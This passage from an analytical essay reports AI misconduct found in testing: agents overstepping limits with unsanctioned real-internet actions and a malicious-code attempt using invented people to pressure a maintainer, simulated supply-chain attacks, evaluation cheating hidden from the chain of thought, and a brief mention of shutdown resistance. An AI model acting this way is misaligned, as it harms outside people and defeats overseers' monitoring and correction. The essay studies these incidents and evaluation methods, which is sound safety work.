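| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Cheating can also spoil measurements of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

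METR normally marks attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data left. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It gave no percentage for the cheating, and noted that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

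(The post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A company's power to stop publication is another possible source of selection bias.)

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes actions that AI agents took outside a test environment. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. The worst was a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, in which the agent invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

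The average was 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero count is weak evidence of a low rate. If the 44 runs were independent, they would rule out only rates above about 6.6% for the five models taken together. Each model had about nine runs on average, and nine runs with a count of zero rule out only rates above 28%.

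AISI then built a simulation to look for the same kind of behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed such an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks were simulated, so no real software was at risk.

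### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

The 29.2% is a useful result, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra attacks somebody's software in ordinary use. AISI designed its simulation to find out whether earlier incidents would recur, and switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

The conditions in the August report were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters there too, and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI agrees that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, but notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had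 the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Socket, a company that sells software security, reports the figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks.

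Astra's rate in AISI's simulation was more than 400 times its rate in OpenAI's. The two organisations counted different things in different situations, so both figures may be right, and Astra may be safer than Sol at office work but more dangerous in a hacking exercise. OpenAI has an interest in a favourable result, and AISI has some reason to choose hard cases because it exists to find dangerous behaviour.

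To estimate a failure rate in ordinary use from a test, you would need to know how often users put the model in a similar situation. If one task in 10,000 (an invented figure) resembled AISI's simulation, and Astra behaved there as it did in the test, it would complete an attack in about 3 tasks in 100,000, or about 29 attacks a day if people gave it a million tasks a day. The filters that AISI had switched off would stop some of these attacks.

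Repeated runs of one model also contain less information than their number suggests. If n runs come in groups of m, such as m attempts at the same task, and the correlation within a group is ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent runs:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would be about 11% to 17.5%. If they were instead 25 attempts at each of 19 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same task, they would give about as much information as 82 independent runs, and the interval would be about 8% to 23%. This correlation matters less for comparisons between models if all of them face the same tasks.

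The runs in the August incident depended on one another more directly. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 may therefore be closer to one serious failure with consequences than to nine separate ones.

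Testers also learn little about the next model from repeated runs of the current one. The three OpenAI models in the September simulation had rates of 0%, 6.3% and 29.2%, in order of release. A prediction of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour based on GPT-5.5's clean record would have been badly wrong. Choosing a reference class is especially hard when developers replace the models every few months.

A test can also understate the danger. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Testers may also miss what a model does. In AISI's cheating tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. One of OpenAI's measures tracks how far a model reasons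 about how it is being graded or monitored. OpenAI revised its documentation for Astra to stress that this measure covers only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. It would therefore miss a model that games the test without writing about it.

A measured rate of misconduct can fall because models misbehave less or because testers become less likely to detect it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour, because OpenAI would then probably catch worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

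### Anecdotes in research on scheming

Some researchers go further than counting misconduct and argue that AI systems may be "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such moments thrilled scientists. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and the field collapsed after he published this.

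Summerfield and colleagues' first complaint was that many claims about scheming depend on anecdotes. In the best-known one, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell this often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the site for the model, which couldn't browse the web. As with the skulls and the cats, the story had a real event behind it, but people strengthened its moral in retelling it.

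Summerfield and colleagues also found that studies often lacked a proper control. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers warned governments about models that hide their abilities, but the result could equally be explained by the model following instructions. In a study of chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves as hacking the game, though such moves might just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that study's claim that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

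Their third complaint was that researchers had no clear theory of what would count as evidence. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task at all costs and obeying a command to shut down, and set them in a sinister story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would see that as a threat. Their last complaint was that words like "pretending" imply a settled identity behind the act, while a language model can play almost any role, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one.

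They did not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they said that some of the research was already good. Their own paper contains an error of the kind they warn about. It gives contradictory results for an experiment on whether models admit to having used a hint. In one passage, models mention the hint in 20–30% of cases, and in another they fail to mention it about 20–30% of the time. The error is small, but a reader who cites the wrong passage will repeat it.

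Researchers in the field had already conceded part of the argument. A study in which a model made an illegal trade and then lied to its manager is presented as an existence proof, not an estimate of how often this would happen, which is a proper use of a single case. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that such caveats don't stop others from citing the study for more than it shows. They recommend that anyone who gives an example also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

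AISI's reports from 2026 largely do this, and they answer some of the objections. The agents in the August incident had no instructions to deceive anyone, so the explanation that models merely follow instructions doesn't fit well. In the September simulation, AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. This is close to the kind of comparison the critics had asked for.

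Mundane explanations still account for some of this behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. That is a poor excuse, but a less alarming failure than a secret plan. The counts also don't establish what the models understood. AISI says its evidence is mixed on how far the agent in the August incident thought it was in a fictional test.

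If the agent did think so, the comparison with an actor fits well. But it was sending messages over the real internet, and the maintainer had to deal with the malicious code and invented people whether or not the agent was playing a role.

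## What the historical cases can teach about verified AI

None of the AI models in those tests had a proof of safety, so the tests don't provide a failure rate for verified AI. The argument from historical cases to verified AI still depends on its third and fourth premises, that the cases are typical of optimized interventions and that verified AI resembles them in the relevant way.

The third premise is poorly supported. People who also counted the harmless interventions have usually found little serious harm. Of 512 insects released against weeds, for example, four were damaging. Those counts have gaps, and nobody has made one for bounties, which supply many of the famous stories. The stories may be typical of bounties, but there is no good reason to think they are typical of policies, programmes and machines in general.

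The fourth premise takes longer to assess, because it depends on which resemblance matters.

### From rat tails to AI

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) apply one theory to both the old stories and AI. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, something easier to observe than the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents and the number of rat tails was the proxy. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that makes it a worse guide to the goal, provided the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal.

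This can happen without anyone cheating, as when a peahen chooses mates by their tails or an AI system searches for whatever scores best. That matters for the fourth premise, since a proof of safety would not involve anyone collecting a bounty.

Their collection of examples has the usual weaknesses. They cite Siebert for the cobra effect, but Siebert had repeated the anecdote without checking it. They also write that Hanoi's rat population surged when the bounty ended and people set their worthless rats free. The cobra story ends the same way, and nobody is known to have counted Hanoi's rats before or after.

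The theory doesn't depend heavily on these stories, though. John and colleagues say that pressure towards failure doesn't guarantee failure. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt, which limits how long the error can last. They also say that nobody has rigorously tested their idea that complexity makes failure more likely. The theory gives a reason to look for failures, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen.

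Their reply to commentaries on the article separates open proxy failure, where the proxy was poor from the start, from closed proxy failure, where the proxy gets worse because somebody is optimizing it. The distinction is useful for AI. If the specification for a dam's controller leaves out the fish, the failure is open, and adding them would help. But if the controller then satisfies the formal definition of "healthy fish" without keeping the fish healthy, the failure is closed, and adding more clauses may only shift the problem elsewhere.

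John and colleagues leave a full analysis of AI to others, and nobody seems to have published the complete argument from historical cases to AI with a safety proof. Writers on AI who want an illustration often use legends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) begins with King Midas, who starved because his food turned to gold. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth due to appear in 2026, quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp. Readers are less likely to mistake these legends for evidence than the cobra story.

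### What a proof covers

The central worry about verified AI doesn't depend on any cases, historical or legendary. Two dams could have the same gates, rainfall and controller, with salmon living below only one of them. Engineers could prove that the water never goes over the top, using a world model that includes the water level, the inflow and the gates.

The same proof holds for both dams, so nobody can deduce from it what will happen to the salmon. In general, anything proved from a world model holds in every world that fits the model, and those worlds can differ in anything the model leaves out. Adding the salmon to the model is not enough to protect them, since the proof covers only what the specification requires.

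This establishes the weaker conclusion, that a verified system *could* harm something its designers left out, with more certainty than any story about snakes. But it doesn't show that the salmon are in danger, because the flow that prevents floods may also suit fish. To expect harm, you need a reason to think the controller will push the omitted variable the wrong way.

### When leaving something out does harm

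Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supply such a reason, in the form of a theorem. They imagine a person who cares about a number of things and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- The person always prefers more of each thing, if nothing else changes.
- All the things compete for limited resources. A cost function rises with every one of them, and a state of the world is possible only if its cost stays within a limit.
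- Each thing has a lowest possible level.
- The robot's objective rises with each thing it mentions, and the robot keeps changing the world until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

The first proof shows that if the robot settles into a final state, everything its objective omits is at its lowest level in that state. If some omitted thing were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise something the objective counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

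This may not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. But their main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. For any level of well-being, however low, the robot's optimization will bring the person down to that level or below if something omitted from its objective can fall far enough. The theorem holds for every incomplete objective and every route the robot might take, as long as the combination of preferences and costs is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves well-being below the chosen level. They also prove the converse. If compactness fails, some incomplete objective lets the robot raise its score as far as possible without driving well-being down for good.

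Neth illustrates this with a small example. His two variables are happiness and beauty, but they could also be the electricity from a dam (x) and the health of the river below it (y). The total value is x + y, and the possible states are those in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The controller's objective is x alone.

Suppose both start at 3, for a total of 6, and neither can go below zero. The limit leaves enough slack for the controller to raise x to about 3.6 without lowering the river's value, which lifts the total to about 6.6. After that, each increase in electricity lowers the river's value by more than it adds. The controller continues until the river's value is zero and both x and the total are about 4.25.

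The outcome depends heavily on how far the river can decline and on where things stood at the start:

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final total | Change if both start at 3 | Change if both start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

In the bottom row, the river can get so bad that no amount of electricity makes up for it. In the top row, ruining the river leaves a country that starts with little of either slightly better off.

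Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Say the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two, a total of 16. If it optimizes only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.07 for each and 0 for the others, a limited loss that brings the total to 14.1. Strictly, the example doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the sum of squares is supposed to rise with each value, but the square of a negative number falls as the number rises.

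Neth has three main objections to the theorem. It concerns only the long run. It doesn't guarantee any loss if the omitted things can't fall far enough, as the top row shows. And compactness rules out any limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even if such a limit exists. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted thing is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it hits that minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. If neither variable in the example can go below zero, the condition holds when both start at 3 but not when both start at 2.

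Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real project, because an engineer can ask whether the specification omits anything whose ruin would outweigh every possible benefit. But neither condition includes an estimate of how often real deployments meet it, and finding out would require examining deployments.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results also may not always hold, because they depend mostly on the assumption that everything people care about competes for the same resources. Real interventions sometimes leave an omitted variable unchanged or even improve it, as when birds multiplied at the Sydapet farm.

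The system's objective, not its safety proof, pushes variables down, and the specification only prevents this for the variables it protects. A controller that maximizes electricity within a proven flood limit treats the river much as Neth's controller does. One that merely keeps the water below a certain level, and has no other objective, may never meet the theorem's conditions. The resemblance that matters for the fourth premise is therefore that the system pushes hard to raise some target while an unprotected variable competes with it.

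### Where the comparison breaks down

In some respects history probably makes verified AI look more dangerous than it is. The officials who set up the snake bounties wrote down no model of the world, so nobody could examine it for missing variables before the first payment. A verified system has to have a world model and a specification in formal terms, and a fisheries biologist could ask the designers where the salmon are. (This helps less if the model is too large or too strange for a biologist to read.)

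Many of the past programmes also faced people with a motive to exploit them. A Hanoi resident who cut off a rat's tail for the bounty and let the rat go knew that the government wanted fewer rats. Engineers who verify a dam have no such opponent, unless the AI system itself behaves like one. If it finds a trick that breaks the specification within the world model, the proof will fail and the verifier will reject it, so only tricks that exploit an error or omission in the specification or the model will get through.

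In other respects the historical cases may be too reassuring, because past programmes were mostly weak optimizers. Hunters at Fort Benning, for example, went home at night and preferred big males to the animals that mattered. In Neth's example, the early stage of optimization does some good and the damage comes later, so a programme that never gets past the early stage will look harmless. If most past interventions stopped there, even a perfect base rate for them would understate the harm a much stronger optimizer might do. Neth adds that optimization pressure in AI training will probably grow if developers keep using more computing power, and that a failure matters far more in a system used worldwide.

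It also matters how quickly people can make corrections. Madras cut its snake reward about a year after starting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that regular human correction can keep a robot beneficial, but only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

Current AI already provides at least one example of an incomplete instruction. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's August 2026 incident gave no rules for using the internet. The incident involved no proof, but a formal specification could have the same gap.

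### A nearer reference class: verified software

Programmers have been writing software with machine-checked proofs for years, and these programs are the closest thing to a track record for verified AI. They do much simpler jobs than an advanced AI system would, but they have a specification, a verifier and assumptions about the outside world, and the bounties had none of these.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must keep their copies of some data in agreement even when a machine crashes, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it, and checked it for mistakes found in other systems.

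The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The other five were in specifications or in the tools around the verifier. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs.

Several bugs came from false assumptions about the software's environment. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If a message was lost, clients of the receiving server might never see the update. If one arrived twice, the server applied an old update again, and a client could read a reply but not the request it answered. Verdi's programmers assumed that each time the server read from the network, it would get a client's whole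 request. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed.

IronFleet had a bug that looks more like an omitted variable. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers proved that a counter could reach any value after a single instruction to add one and still meet the specification. The developers did not regard this as a bug, because they understood the intended guarantee differently, but anyone who relied on the counter might have.

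The verifier's core was sound in all these cases, and the fault was in the program that ran it. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the tool that read its output stopped after the first message, which reported no errors, and missed the second, which reported the crash. The tool would then accept any program, including one that asserted something false.

The evidence on compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, is similar. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations are correct, all outside the part that the proof covered. Later testers found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers, but by the mid-2010s they had apparently found no test that made the proved part of CompCert produce wrong code.

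The proofs seem to have worked, and the bugs came from the assumptions behind them. This supports a modest version of the fourth premise. But most of these bugs broke what the programmers were trying to get right, such as the agreement between copies. They are evidence that world models contain errors, but much weaker evidence about side effects on third parties, because hardly anyone was looking for those in three research prototypes.

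The record is also small. If every verified system had the same chance of a protocol bug that eight months' work would reveal, finding none in three systems would rule out only chances above 63%. All three systems had bugs outside the proof, but even if they were a random sample, that would show only that at least about 37% of verified systems have such bugs.

### Selection bias in the record of verified software

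Fonseca and colleagues chose three state-of-the-art systems rather than a random sample, and the programmers were presumably unusually able. They concentrated on source code and specifications, and warn that they may have missed bugs in other parts. Researchers who spend months on a verified program and find no bugs may also have more trouble publishing, in which case the literature would overstate how often such programs have bugs.

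A larger bias towards safety comes from the choice of what to verify. People tend to write proofs for components with a clear definition of correctness. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four widely used systems without proofs. Only 12, about 2%, were protocol bugs, compared with 230 in the code for storing data on a single machine and 160 in the management tools. The clean record of the three verified systems therefore concerns a small part of what goes wrong in a working system, though a protocol bug may be worse than most.

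Fonseca and colleagues reported 12 protocol bugs in ordinary systems and none in the verified ones. They think the proofs helped, but warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the ordinary systems had far more features, users and programmers. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) asked instead which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. That is the right question for someone deciding whether to pay for a proof, but the study wasn't designed to answer it.

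Verified AI would make the choice of what to verify matter even more, because "no human comes to harm" doesn't have an agreed definition the way a correct protocol does.

### Can a proof allow for what its authors left out?

To allow for errors in the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues propose conservative models, stated uncertainty and monitoring after deployment. How well each works depends on whether the model misrepresents a variable or omits it.

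A conservative model, which allows for a range of behaviour, would have helped Chapar. If the programmers had modelled a network that could lose or repeat any message, their proof would have failed until they fixed the program. Chapar's developers later suggested changes of this kind. But a model can be conservative only about the variables it contains, and being cautious about everything would prevent any action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people must guard against the worst a robot could do to the things its objective omits, the best policy is to switch it off at once.

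Stating uncertainty means discounting the proof for the chance that the model is wrong. In Dalrymple and colleagues' illustration, that chance is one in a thousand at each step. For a system that takes one step a second, this would leave a guaranteed confidence of about 3% after an hour. Keeping it at 90% for a day would require a chance of error of at most about one in 800,000 at each step. These figures are worst cases, since a model that is right at one step will often be right at later ones. Someone still has to justify the chance of error they use, and the best justification would be a record of how similar models had done. The discount also doesn't cover omissions from the specification, so salmon that it leaves out could die even if the model predicts the water level perfectly.

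There is some evidence for monitoring after deployment. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the assumptions at the edges of the three verified systems, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests gave the verifier cases that ought to fail and checked that they did. This takes little effort, and anyone who relies on a verifier should do it. Because the tests look for kinds of bug that the researchers had already found, they would probably catch a smaller share of the bugs in the next system.

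Monitors that check listed assumptions can't detect a variable that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people regularly revise the robot's objective to include the things that matter most at the time. In their model this guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. If the robot also leaves everything else unchanged at each step, it eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure everything they care about and how much each thing currently matters, even though they used a proxy because they couldn't.

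Neth's own suggestion is to optimize for a while, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge, since people need only notice whether life is improving overall. It wouldn't have caught the harm from the thistle seed weevil quickly, because most people thought things were improving. It also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. He notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

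Better world models might help. The 2026 proposal for models that an agent can both learn and formally analyse would allow a new variable to be added once data about it arrived, but someone would still have to collect those data, such as salmon counts in the dam example.

Proponents can reasonably say that a proof with gaps is better than no proof, and critics that a proof may persuade people to run a system longer and on a larger scale than they otherwise would. Whether the benefit outweighs the added risk depends on how often the gaps turn out to matter and how people behave once they have a proof, so neither side can settle the question by argument.

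### A register of verified systems

We don't know what share of verified AI deployments seriously harm something their proofs don't cover. People could measure this if they started keeping records before the harm occurs. The world register of insects released to control weeds is a good model, except that the follow-up would have to be planned.

A register for verified AI would need a few rules:

1. The developer enrols every deployment before it begins, so that nobody can leave out the failures or add the successes later.
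2. The entry includes the world model's variables, the specification, the assumptions behind the proof and a list of things the designers knowingly left out. Independent reviewers add their own list.
3. Somebody other than the developer measures a selection of the omitted variables before the system starts and at fixed dates afterwards. Where possible, they take the same measurements at a similar site without the system.
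4. The entry defines serious harm in advance, preferably on a graded scale like the one for weed insects, and gives the date of the last check.
5. Systems that the developer withdraws stay in the register, with the reason.

Reviewers will overlook some variables, so the people near a deployment should also have an easy way to report what they notice. Somebody should interview them too, as Oxman and colleagues interviewed the teachers.

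The register should also measure how much harm it misses. Suppose that routine reports from 1,000 deployments reveal 10 with serious harm. Investigators then pick 100 of the 1,000 at random, examine them thoroughly, and find three with serious harm. That suggests about 30 harmful deployments among the 1,000, so the routine reports would have missed about two thirds of them. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a useful audit would need to be several times larger. Even a small one would give some idea of how far to trust the routine reports.

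A thousand dams with the same controller and specification should be treated more like one case than a thousand, as with the bus routes under one contract. The register should therefore group deployments by system and report the rate per system as well as per site.

It should record benefits too, along with proposals that regulators refused, so that the cost of caution is visible.

Follow-up is the hardest part to get right. Harm like the thistle weevil's can take decades to discover, but even a ten-year result would probably describe an AI system that nobody uses any more. The register could report at one, three and ten years, and let readers decide how well results from an old system apply to a new one. The early figures would be the most relevant to current systems, but they would leave out any harm discovered later.

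Companies have little reason to enrol voluntarily, particularly if they expect bad results. A government or an insurer could make enrolment a condition of calling a system "verified". Verified AI for open-ended tasks barely exists yet, so a trial could begin with compilers, controllers and other software that already has proofs, while there are still few enough to list.
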